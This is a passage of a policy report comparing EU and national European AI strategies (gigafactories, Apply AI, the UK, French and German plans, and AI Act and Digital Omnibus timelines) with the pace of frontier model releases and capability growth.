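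The sites will still depend on American suppliers. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* says the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware. The letters show that the companies want to sell, but would not protect Europe from a US export ban. Negele and colleagues think a ban on advanced chips may be the most acute near-term risk to European AI, because it would quickly slow development. A gigafactory that already had its chips installed could keep running for a while, but it could not add more or replace them.

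### Apply AI and AI in Science

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) addresses the problem that more computing power does little for a factory or hospital that doesn't use AI. It encourages companies and public bodies to follow an "AI first policy", which means considering AI when they look for ways to solve a problem, while weighing its risks. The strategy starts from the premise that AI is advancing at an unprecedented pace and could reshape whole industries. Its passage on defence mentions an expectation that frontier models could bring strategic and military superiority.

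The measures are mostly about particular sectors. The Commission plans a network of AI-supported screening centres to detect cancer and heart disease earlier, and a drug discovery contest whose winner would get computing time at the AI factories. For manufacturers, it wants trusted intermediaries to pool data from several companies so that developers can train models on it without exposing trade secrets. It also plans "acceleration pipelines" to take AI-powered robots from the laboratory to the factory floor. The chapters on healthcare, robotics and manufacturing give no completion dates for these measures.

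The Commission set aside about €1 billion for these measures from Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and other existing programmes. Even if all of it went to the EU's 2.2 million manufacturing enterprises, each would receive only about €450. The strategy can therefore pay for demonstrations, training and advice, but companies have to buy and install most of the technology themselves. In its one-year stocktake, the Commission listed adoption among the areas of visible progress. Adoption was already rising as the tools improved, so it will take longer to see whether the strategy itself has made a difference.

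The Commission adopted the AI in Science strategy on the same day. Its main project is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which is meant to pool computing power, data, researchers and funding across the EU. One half of RAISE, "Science for AI", supports basic research on AI, and the other, "AI in Science", helps researchers in fields such as biology use it. The strategy also set aside €600 million from Horizon Europe to give scientists better access to computing power.

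The action plan promised a pilot phase in 2026, and delivery has begun on schedule. By February of that year, the Commission had opened a call for the "Science for AI" part, according to its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. But much of the promised computing capacity depends on the gigafactories. Until they open, scientists will have to share the existing supercomputers and AI factories with start-ups and other users.

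### Two Frontier AI Initiatives

Two overlapping schemes go by the name Frontier AI Initiative. The European Commission announced its European Frontier AI Initiative in the Apply AI Strategy, to strengthen the EU's competitiveness, sovereignty and security in advanced AI. France and Germany made a pledge on frontier AI, involving public and private partners, at their summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The Commission says it launched its initiative at that summit, so the two were probably closely linked from the start.

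There is little sign that the Franco-German version became a programme of its own. Two weeks after the summit, the two governments reported on it to the other member states in a note, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The note mentions frontier AI in a single phrase in a list of commitments and gives no budget, staff or timetable for it. The more specific follow-up was a joint task force on digital sovereignty in general. The German government's account, *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (German Federal Chancellery, 2025), does not name the initiative, though it mentions more than €12 billion in company investment pledges. Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, found few surprises in the summit's political announcements.

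Germany's Next Frontier AI Challenge adds to the confusion because it has a similar name, but it is a national scheme. SPRIND (2026), the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is spending €125 million on the competition, in which ten European teams are pursuing alternatives to today's large language models. It runs until autumn 2028.

The Commission's initiative has mainly brought together experts and existing programmes. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's activities as expert meetings, coordination of research investment, common approaches to safety and evaluation, and links between supercomputing centres. The initiative's Expert Forum first met online on 23 April 2026. The experts said the most urgent priorities for the next two years were computing infrastructure and the energy to power it, and warned that weaker models were an imperfect substitute for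 frontier models. The European Commission said in July that the AI Office would rank their recommendations and work with others to carry them out.

The experts also thought the next one to two years could be decisive. Counting from their meeting, that period ends between April 2027 and April 2028, before the gigafactories, Europe's largest computing project, are due to open.

The clearest product so far is a planned open model with at least 400 billion parameters. In February 2026 the Commission and the EuroHPC JU launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest to train it. In June the Commission announced that a group led by the Italian company Domyn had won (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The group's model is to cover all 24 official EU languages and perform at the forefront of global AI.

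The prize makes that last goal difficult. According to European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. Suppose that all EuroHPC machines together had 100,000 advanced chips. The winner's share would be 2,500, a fortieth of a full gigafactory. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second and the training run used 40% of that speed, a year would provide

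2,500 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

This is enough to cross the AI Act's 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk, but only about a third of the largest training run of 2025, on the forecasts that Negele and colleagues cite. With fivefold growth a year, the largest run of 2027 would use about 80 times as much computing power. The estimate is rough. The consortium may add computing power of its own, and better algorithms would also narrow the gap. The model seems unlikely to match the best general-purpose models, but it might do very well at tasks in smaller European languages, which American companies have less reason to prioritize.

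### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The gigafactories would cover only part of Europe's need for computing, because most firms will run AI through ordinary cloud services. In the action plan, the European Commission acknowledged that the EU had less data centre capacity than the United States and China and relied heavily on sites that others controlled. It aimed to at least triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years and to meet the needs of businesses and public administrations by 2035. Tripling capacity in five to seven years requires growth of 17 to 25% a year.

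Permits are a large obstacle to building data centres. The Commission estimated that developers often wait more than 48 months for a building permit and the related environmental approvals. A company that applied in December 2026 and waited four years could start building at the end of 2030. The planned Cloud and AI Development Act would simplify permits for data centres that use energy and water efficiently, and give them access to other public support. Faster permits will not help much where the electricity grid has no spare capacity, which the Commission plans to address in a separate roadmap for the energy sector.

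The Act's second purpose is sovereignty, here meaning that a foreign company or government cannot easily cut off a service or access its data. The proposal sets four sovereignty levels for cloud services so that public bodies can ask for more European control where more is at stake. A town library might accept an American provider that stores data in Europe, while a defence ministry might insist on a service that no foreign government could order to shut down. Negele and colleagues had already questioned whether the scale in an earlier scheme, the EU Cloud Sovereignty Framework, was robust enough.

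Control of the cloud does not guarantee access to the best models. A European provider can run a model that its developer has published for download, but needs the owner's permission to offer a closed one. If Anthropic or OpenAI withheld a model from Europe, even a data centre with the highest sovereignty level would have to use a different one.

The Commission proposed the Act in June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The National's *Making our own choices* (2026) reports that the package would include €200 billion of private investment. InvestAI's headline figure is also €200 billion, but not all of that is private, and the two totals may overlap. As of December 2026, Parliament and the Council had not yet agreed on the Act, so it had not shortened any permit waits.

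### Snabe's blueprint

The Commission appointed Snabe, a former chairman of Siemens, alongside the June package. His brief, set out in the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, ranged from data centres and supercomputers to semiconductor supply and included an evidence-based report. He delivered his blueprint less than six months later.

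Snabe believes Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) summarises his demands as simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. Certification matters most for products such as medical devices and industrial machines, where a manufacturer may have a working AI system long before it can legally sell it.

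The blueprint contains ten interventions with a 2030 horizon and names six priority sectors, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*. It also proposes reforming taxation and the welfare state. These reforms go further than the Commission's earlier AI strategies, which concentrated on infrastructure, adoption and skills. They make sense if AI could displace enough work to reduce the income taxes and social contributions that pay for pensions and healthcare. But they are among the hardest proposals to carry out, because member states run their own welfare systems and any one of them can veto an EU tax measure.

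Snabe's window closes between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028, counting from the day he set it out. Even if the EuroHPC JU meets its schedule, the gigafactories may open a few months after the window closes. Simpler rules and faster certification could take effect sooner, but only where the Commission or national authorities can act without a new law. This probably favours guidance, procurement and changes in how agencies handle applications.

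The blueprint has no funding of its own, and a well-known author and von der Leyen's backing do not ensure that governments will act on it. The 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, had both. A year later, EU institutions and governments had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11%, according to an index that Negele and colleagues cite. Still, the report changed how officials discuss competitiveness, and some of the remaining recommendations may take longer than a year to carry out.

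### Scenarios, triggers and review dates

A strategy can allow for fast AI progress without predicting when it will come. It can at least set a date for the next review, and it can also describe what the EU would do if AGI arrived early or name an event that would force a revision. For example, it could require the Commission to revise its plan within 90 days if a model can complete a month of skilled work without help.

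The AI Continent Action Plan has none of these. After a year, the Commission reported on whether it was delivering the plan, but it could have delivered all of it on time and still found that the technology had moved on. On regulation, the Commission wanted to gain experience with the AI Act and evaluate its effects before considering any new AI legislation. The Act does set dates for its own evaluation.

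InvestAI sets a funding target that is not tied to the pace of AI. The gigafactory tender requires sites to expand in a second phase, but it sets the increase as a fixed multiple of today's AI factories, regardless of what laboratories elsewhere have built by then.

Apply AI comes closer to a strategy that can adjust. The European Commission promised to update and extend it continuously, with advice from industry, public bodies and other participants in its governance scheme. It also planned an AI Observatory to develop indicators and follow trends. The Commission set no date or triggering event for updates, so officials could respond within weeks of a breakthrough or leave the text unchanged for years. The AI Office has likewise promised to publish updates on the Frontier AI Initiative but has not said when.

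Snabe's blueprint has a deadline for action rather than a trigger, so the date stays the same if AI moves faster or slower than he expects. An AI-generated summary of Gaveas's article mentions a first assessment of progress in March 2027. This may be a confusion with Snabe's report, which he had originally planned to deliver that month.

The action plan makes one provision for emergencies. The European Commission described new access rules that let the EuroHPC JU allocate computing time directly to strategic EU projects or for crisis management. A public agency could use these rules to get computing power quickly if a new model caused serious harm, but the Commission did not define which AI events would count as a crisis.

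## What do national governments plan?

Much of Europe's response to fast AI progress depends on member states. They are expected to supply about half of the public money for the gigafactories, and they run their own schools, welfare systems and security services. Most of their AI plans are about research, start-ups and wider use of AI by firms, and several have expired or soon will.

### Eight countries compared

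The table gives the latest plan confirmed as adopted in each country, plus Germany's older AI strategy. Governments may have amended some of the smaller plans since. Ages are in years as of 5 December 2026. The last column counts the main models OpenAI has released since each plan was adopted, out of these 14: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The counts are minimums because the list omits intermediate versions such as GPT-4.5 and models from Anthropic and Google.

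| Country and plan | Adopted | Age | End or last target | Public money | AGI or loss of control | Revision date | OpenAI models since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | 1.9 | 2030 | £2 billion for compute; up to £500 million for Sovereign AI | In ministers' statements of late 2026 | None known | 8 |
| France: third phase of national strategy | February 2025 | 1.8 | 2030 | €655 million added in June 2026; total unclear | Not among its four priorities | None known | 8 |
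| Germany: High-Tech Agenda | July 2025 | 1.4 | 2030 | Unconfirmed for AI | Unconfirmed | None known | 7 |
| Germany: AI Strategy | November 2018, updated December 2020 | 8.1 | 2025 | €5 billion | Sets human-level AI aside | None known | 14 |
| Netherlands: vision on generative AI | January 2024 | 2.9 | None known | About €205 million through the earlier AiNed programme | Unconfirmed | None known | 10 |
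| Spain: AI Strategy 2024 | May 2024 | 2.6 | 2025 | €1.5 billion | Unconfirmed | None known | 9 |
| Italy: AI Strategy 2024–2026 | July 2024 | 2.4 | 2026 | Up to €1 billion for investment in AI and other technology firms, under a 2025 law | Unconfirmed | At least every two years, by law | 9 |
| Poland: AI policy | December 2020 | 5.9 | 2027 for medium-term goals | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None known; ministry drafted a successor to 2030 | 12 |
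| Denmark: Strategic Approach to AI | December 2024 | 2.0 | None known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None known | 8 |

Even the newest plan predates at least seven OpenAI models. Spanish ministers approved their strategy on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o. A new model matters more for a plan that makes assumptions about what AI can do, or how much computing power a country needs to keep up, than for a plan to train teachers, which would not become obsolete.

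Italy is the only country in the table with a known legal duty to revise its strategy regularly. Its 2025 AI law requires a ministerial committee to approve a strategy at least every two years. That is still slow compared with frontier development, since one laboratory would release about 11 leading models in two years at the median pace of early 2026.

A single document can also misrepresent a government's thinking. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging a country by all its laws, institutions, funding programmes and guidance, because comparing only the best-known text can hide both strengths and gaps. In Britain, for example, ministers now talk about AI in terms that are hard to find in the official plan.

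### The United Kingdom

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 actions. Some are meant to provide computing power, data and skills, others to spread AI through public services and businesses, and the rest to build up British AI companies. In a 2026 update with the same title, ministers reported that they had met 38 of the 50.

Some of the results are easy to verify. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened in July 2025, and AI now assists with a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays. Other results are less complete than they sound. The government designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity, and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment. But it also listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. Industry partners had delivered over a million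 AI courses towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030, but one worker can take several courses, so the number of workers trained may be lower.

Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, objects that the government was measuring activity. A dashboard of launched programmes doesn't show whether firms became more productive. The criticism is fair, though 12 months was probably too short for most of these measures to affect productivity figures.

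The computing target is easier to compare with the frontier. An infographic published with the update, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), puts AI computing capacity at 2 exaflops in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 by 2030. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. If the country reached its target and used all of that capacity for a single training run at 40% efficiency, a year would provide

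420 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^27 operations.

This would be about 50 times the largest training run of 2025, but only a twentieth of the 10^29-operation runs that some experts expect before 2030. The capacity would not let Britain train a leading general-purpose model on public machines, though it could still be very useful for drug discovery, safety research and smaller models.

The UK government set up the Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. In April 2026 the unit launched its support for start-ups, which the government described as combining investment, visas, access to supercomputers and research funding. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* puts the typical investment at about £1 million to £10 million, plus up to a million hours on advanced AI chips. At £10 million each, the original fund could back 50 companies.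 On the assumptions used earlier for the EU's model contest, a million chip-hours provides roughly 1.4 × 10^24 operations, about a seventh of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

The fund's recent choices suggest it is looking for gaps in the supply chain. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the fund invested in Fractile, which develops AI chips in Bristol and London. Twelve days later it backed the defence company Agon together with a national security fund, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). If Fractile succeeds, Britain will have chips that foreign laboratories want to buy, which may be more useful in a dispute than a second-rate model of its own.

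The UK government has added a larger programme for hardware, worth £1.1 billion. Its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) presents chips and advanced materials as necessary for delivering the original action plan. The announcement, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, allots £750 million to a national AI supercomputer, including £150 million promised for novel chips before they are ready. A start-up with a promised customer can raise money more easily, but the state may end up with chips that perform worse than NVIDIA's.

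None of this guarantees access to the best models. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that Members of Parliament have warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told the magazine that British firms could host their systems at home and switch between suppliers, but would still be strategically dependent if the most capable models stayed under foreign control. The government's own plans rely partly on foreign models. In October 2026 it announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

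In the same announcement, the Treasury gave the Sovereign AI Fund another £60 million and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, another £120 million. By then, ministers were talking about AI very differently. In January, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had written of "extraordinary speed" and its benefits for healthcare, skills and growth. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who now sat in cabinet, said that Britain was crossing into "the age of super intelligence". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised legislation wherever necessary.

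On 30 November Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, went further, warning that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not be sure of controlling. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he created an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency. Its principles include independent checks on developers and the ability to notice and step in when AI goes wrong.

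These are commitments to organise and negotiate, and the spending plans do not yet reflect them. On the same day, Liz Kendall, who had signed the January update as technology secretary, wrote that AI had not so far been a top priority for the government. *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) proposes putting AI at the centre of Burnham's forthcoming ten-year plan and the next spending review. Burnham was describing a change that might come within a few years, so a ten-year plan would need early review dates to be of much use.

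### France

France has had a national AI strategy since 2018, and has adapted the plan but spent the money slowly. The most detailed account is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court.

The first phase of France's AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, mainly supported research, creating centres of excellence, doctoral programmes and the Jean Zay supercomputer. The OECD's *National Strategy on AI* (2025) gives the phase's budget as €1.85 billion, but the auditors put the state's actual contribution at €1.3 billion and found that officials had tracked it poorly. Plans to train workers and help the most exposed industries mostly achieved little.

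The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy. The government announced it in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and started most of the work in 2023. Nobody had planned for generative AI, so officials moved money towards it. The auditors credit this effort with some of France's later success. At the start of 2023 the country had one company building generative AI models, and within months it had about ten. But the government also cut the originally announced budget by a third, to €1.1 billion. By 30 June 2025, with six months of the three-year period left, it had used only 35% of the funds. The planned large-scale adoption did not happen.

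President Emmanuel Macron announced the third phase of France's AI strategy around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its priorities are computing infrastructure, talent, wider use of AI, and trustworthy AI. In the launch document, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the French government also promised to help people through the changes so that AI did not create a new digital divide. The strategy then changed at two trade and investment fairs and again with a business plan in July. The auditors thought the sums announced by then were far below those of the earlier phases.

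That business plan, the French government's *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), has the clearest targets. By 2030, all large French groups, 80% of small and medium-sized companies and half of very small firms should be using AI. When the plan came out, 13% of small and medium-sized companies were using it. *L'entreprise 5.0*, a report for the French Senate by Michallet and Garnier (2026), found that use by smaller firms nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but that 32% of these firms did not intend to adopt AI soon. If that share holds among small and medium-sized companies, the government can reach 80% only if some of them change their minds.

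Franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI in June 2026. This equals about 60% of the second phase's budget. The money comes under France 2030, an existing investment plan, and will support computing, research and industry, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). Lecornu also promised a French-controlled AI assistant for about a million civil servants and said the domestic intelligence service would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product.

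The auditors' main complaint was that the state began the third phase, like the second, without properly evaluating what came before. They wanted a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, with its own budget and authority over the agencies involved. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale also asked the government, in a written question, for the results of the first two phases, target by target. One target was to win 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI, the kind built into cars and machines, by 2025.

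France's recent diplomacy addresses frontier AI more directly than its national strategy does. In November 2026 it published a "Paris Call" for safe and secure advanced AI. The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026) points out that frontier models are developed across national borders, which is a reason for governments to act together. It is a joint appeal and does not add a safety budget or a deadline to the national strategy.

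### Germany

In its 2018 strategy, Germany explicitly based its plans on "weak" AI, which solves particular problems, rather than "strong" AI, which has intellectual abilities that equal or exceed those of humans. This was reasonable when the best language models struggled to write a coherent page, but it gave officials no reason to prepare for strong AI. The December 2020 update raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion, and that funding period ended in 2025.

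Germany's research ministry produced a separate AI action plan in 2023, with more than €1.6 billion for the parliamentary term. Since July 2025 the main federal document has been the High-Tech Agenda, which covers AI and five other fields, including quantum technology and fusion. Its headline goal is for AI to generate 10% of economic output by 2030. The government also wants at least one of the EU's gigafactories. The 10% goal will be hard to check because officials could measure AI's contribution in different ways. If a carmaker uses AI to inspect paintwork, for example, they could count the value of the inspection, the paint shop or the whole car.

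Several German ministries share responsibility for AI policy. The Ministry of Research, Technology and Space leads the High-Tech Agenda and research funding. The Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, founded in May 2025, is responsible for applying the AI Act and for the federal government's own digital services. The economics ministry handles industry and electricity supply, the labour ministry studies effects on jobs, and the interior ministry oversees the federal cybersecurity agency. The 16 states are responsible for schools and universities.

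If AI agents began replacing large numbers of junior programmers in Germany, the labour ministry would have to deal with unemployment, the economics ministry with struggling software firms, and the states with computer science courses that no longer led to jobs. Under the German constitution, each minister runs their own department within guidelines set by the chancellor, so no minister could direct the others. This puts expertise where it is needed, but a rapid joint response would depend on the chancellor's office.

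Germany is using SPRIND, the agency behind the Next Frontier AI Challenge, to move faster. SPRIND has more freedom than a ministry to drop weak projects and give more money to strong ones. The €125 million contest is small compared with the old strategy's €5 billion, but it is the part of German policy aimed most directly at frontier AI.

### Are national plans faster than EU ones?

A national government does not need the consent of 26 others, so it should be able to act sooner. The UK's Sovereign AI Unit and the EU's gigafactories are a rough test of this. Britain published the recommendation to create the unit on 13 January 2025 and launched its programme for start-ups 15 months later, on 16 April 2026. The Commission published its action plan on 9 April 2025 and opened the call for gigafactory bids almost 16 months later, on 30 July 2026, when the sites were still about two years away.

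Britain was faster than the EU, but funding a start-up with £10 million is much simpler than commissioning a computing site that costs billions. The EU also had to amend a regulation first.

France and the Commission are a closer match, because both wrote a plan in 2025 to get more businesses using AI, and they took about the same time to do it. France took about five months from launching its third phase in February to publishing *Osez l'IA* in July. The Commission took six months from promising its Apply AI Strategy in April to adopting it in October. France's second phase also shows that a national government can spend slowly even when the EU isn't causing the delay.

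National governments seem to have the largest advantage where one leader can decide alone. Burnham could create a cabinet committee on the day he announced it, and France could change its intelligence service's supplier without consulting other governments. The advantage shrinks when a plan needs a building, a competitive tender or cooperation between ministries, which take time in any country.

### What 27 separate plans can and cannot do

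Nobody knows which policies will work if AI advances quickly, so governments gain something by trying different ones. Germany's contest for new kinds of model is one example. France will soon learn whether a shared assistant helps a million civil servants, and the other 26 governments can study the results before buying their own. If all of them had adopted one EU assistant and it had failed, they would have lost the money and had no alternatives to compare it with. But these experiments only help other countries if governments measure the results, and the French auditors found no thorough evaluation of two phases costing €2.4 billion.

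National plans also suit policies that depend on local institutions. For example, a Danish retraining scheme has to fit Danish unemployment insurance, and a Polish hospital needs tools that work with Polish records.

One large training run can achieve things that many small ones cannot. Suppose Europe had 100,000 advanced chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% efficiency. Used together for 100 days, they would provide about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the largest run of 2025. Divided equally among 27 countries, the same chips would give each country about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, barely above the AI Act's threshold. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and they count fragmented policy at both EU and national level among the main gaps in its preparations.

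European governments and the EU are already duplicating some work on language models. Spain has supported ALIA, the Netherlands GPT-NL and Poland PLLuM, while the EU is backing a multilingual model of its own. The texts that the national projects collect and the specialists they train can contribute to a joint model. But each project has to pay for its own training runs, testing and updates, and none has the budget to match a leading American laboratory.

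Governments have started to coordinate more. In April 2026 French and German business leaders met at the finance ministry in Paris to discuss AI for industry. Their report, *Dialogue franco-allemand des dirigeants sur l'intelligence artificielle pour l'industrie* (Inria, 2026), makes recommendations on shared infrastructure and on sectors such as health, energy and manufacturing. Such meetings can identify common projects, but the participants cannot commit either country's budget.

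EU funding can help coordinate national plans, but it also distorts them. The Cour des comptes warned that ministries may seek European co-financing project by project and end up with a collection of projects the EU was willing to fund instead of a coherent strategy. It recommended agreeing in advance which tasks need the whole continent's resources and leaving the rest to national or local authorities. Under that approach, governments would pool money for frontier-scale computing and keep separate plans for schools, hospitals and small firms.

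## How do EU law and budget timetables compare with model releases?

A national government can rewrite its AI plan at any time, but it cannot change the AI Act or the EU's long-term budget alone. The Act's first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the Commission proposed the law, and the next budget will set spending ceilings until the end of 2034. By comparison, OpenAI has released at least seven main models since August 2025.

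### The AI Act's clock

The Act's duties start in stages, which gives companies time to prepare and governments time to set up supervisors. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendments. The last column shows full months since the proposal.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
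| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on harmful uses of AI apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties; transparency rules apply | 63 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans apply to AI systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 67 |
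| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and credit | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 87 |

Since August 2025, companies offering general-purpose models in the EU have generally had to document them and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. But for the first year, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. OpenAI released six main models in that year, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

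According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The grace period is longer for models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4o. Developers have until August 2027 to bring these models into line with the Act, and by then few customers may still be using them.

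### The Digital Omnibus

High-risk systems are those in which an error could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act's requirements for them were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed these dates by 16 and 12 months respectively. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make sure the high-risk systems they already use comply.

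The main reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that tell companies how to meet a legal requirement. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and were still working on the rest. Many governments were also late in setting up national authorities.

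So the EU postponed these duties because it had not finished the supporting documents and institutions on time, not because AI had moved too fast for the duties themselves. The same problem could affect general-purpose models, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them.

Passing the Omnibus took about eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. That is fast for EU legislation, but in the meantime companies were preparing for a deadline that might be postponed.

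The Commission originally wanted a more flexible timetable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a proposal that tied the new start date to the readiness of standards and assessment bodies, with December 2027 as the latest date for most high-risk systems. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce duties that are hard to meet or pass another amendment.

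Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus mainly gave Brussels more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. This seems a little harsh, because the Omnibus also moved machinery to its own sector rules, let more small companies use a simplified quality system, and banned AI tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so the EU can respond to a new kind of harm fairly quickly when its institutions agree.

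The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office has up to four months to tell national authorities whether it will act on a system they have asked it to address. At the median pace of early 2026, a leading laboratory would release nearly two models in that time.

The postponed date for the high-risk duties falls at the end of the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. But those duties would do little about such a system, because they mainly concern uses such as hiring and medical care. The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to it, and the postponement did not affect the Commission's power to enforce them.

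### Counting releases and doublings

A simple calculation puts these periods on the same scale as AI development. Over *H* months, a laboratory that releases a leading model every *r* months releases

H / r

models. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of

2^(H/d).

The AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models began to apply 51 months after the Act was proposed. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that this horizon doubles every seven months, which would mean about 156-fold growth (2^(51/7)) over those 51 months. METR's data for the period since 2023 give a doubling time of about 129 days, or 4.24 months, which would mean about 4,200-fold growth over 51 months.

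The table repeats the calculation for other periods, using a release cycle of 67 days (2.2 months), the median for leading laboratories in early 2026.

| Period | Months | Releases per laboratory | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: proposal to first general-purpose duties | 51 | 23 | 156 | 4,200 |
| AI Act: political agreement to those duties | 20 | 9 | 7 | 26 |
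| General-purpose duties to their enforcement | 12 | 5 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Postponement of the first high-risk duties | 16 | 7 | 4.9 | 14 |
| Digital Omnibus: proposal to entry into force | 8 | 4 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Time to object to a delegated act | 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Data-centre permits | 48 | 22 | 116 | 2,600 |
| EU budget for 2028–2034 | 84 | 38 | 4,096 | 930,000 |

These figures illustrate the difference in scale, but they are not a history or a forecast. In the first row, for example, the formula gives 23 releases, but OpenAI released only five main models in those 51 months: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The pace was much faster in early 2026 than in 2022.

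The growth figures are also only roughly right for that period. When the Commission proposed the Act, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which had a time horizon of about nine seconds by METR's estimate. GPT-5, released five days after the general-purpose duties began, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, roughly 900 times as long. That increase falls between the two estimates in the table.

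Small errors in the doubling time produce large errors in estimated growth over long periods. The 95% confidence interval for the 129-day estimate runs from 104 to 158 days, so growth over 51 months could be anywhere from about 900-fold to 31,000-fold. METR also has no consistent series for the whole period. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR did not test the pre-2023 models on its newer set of tasks, and that the choice of tasks affects the trend.

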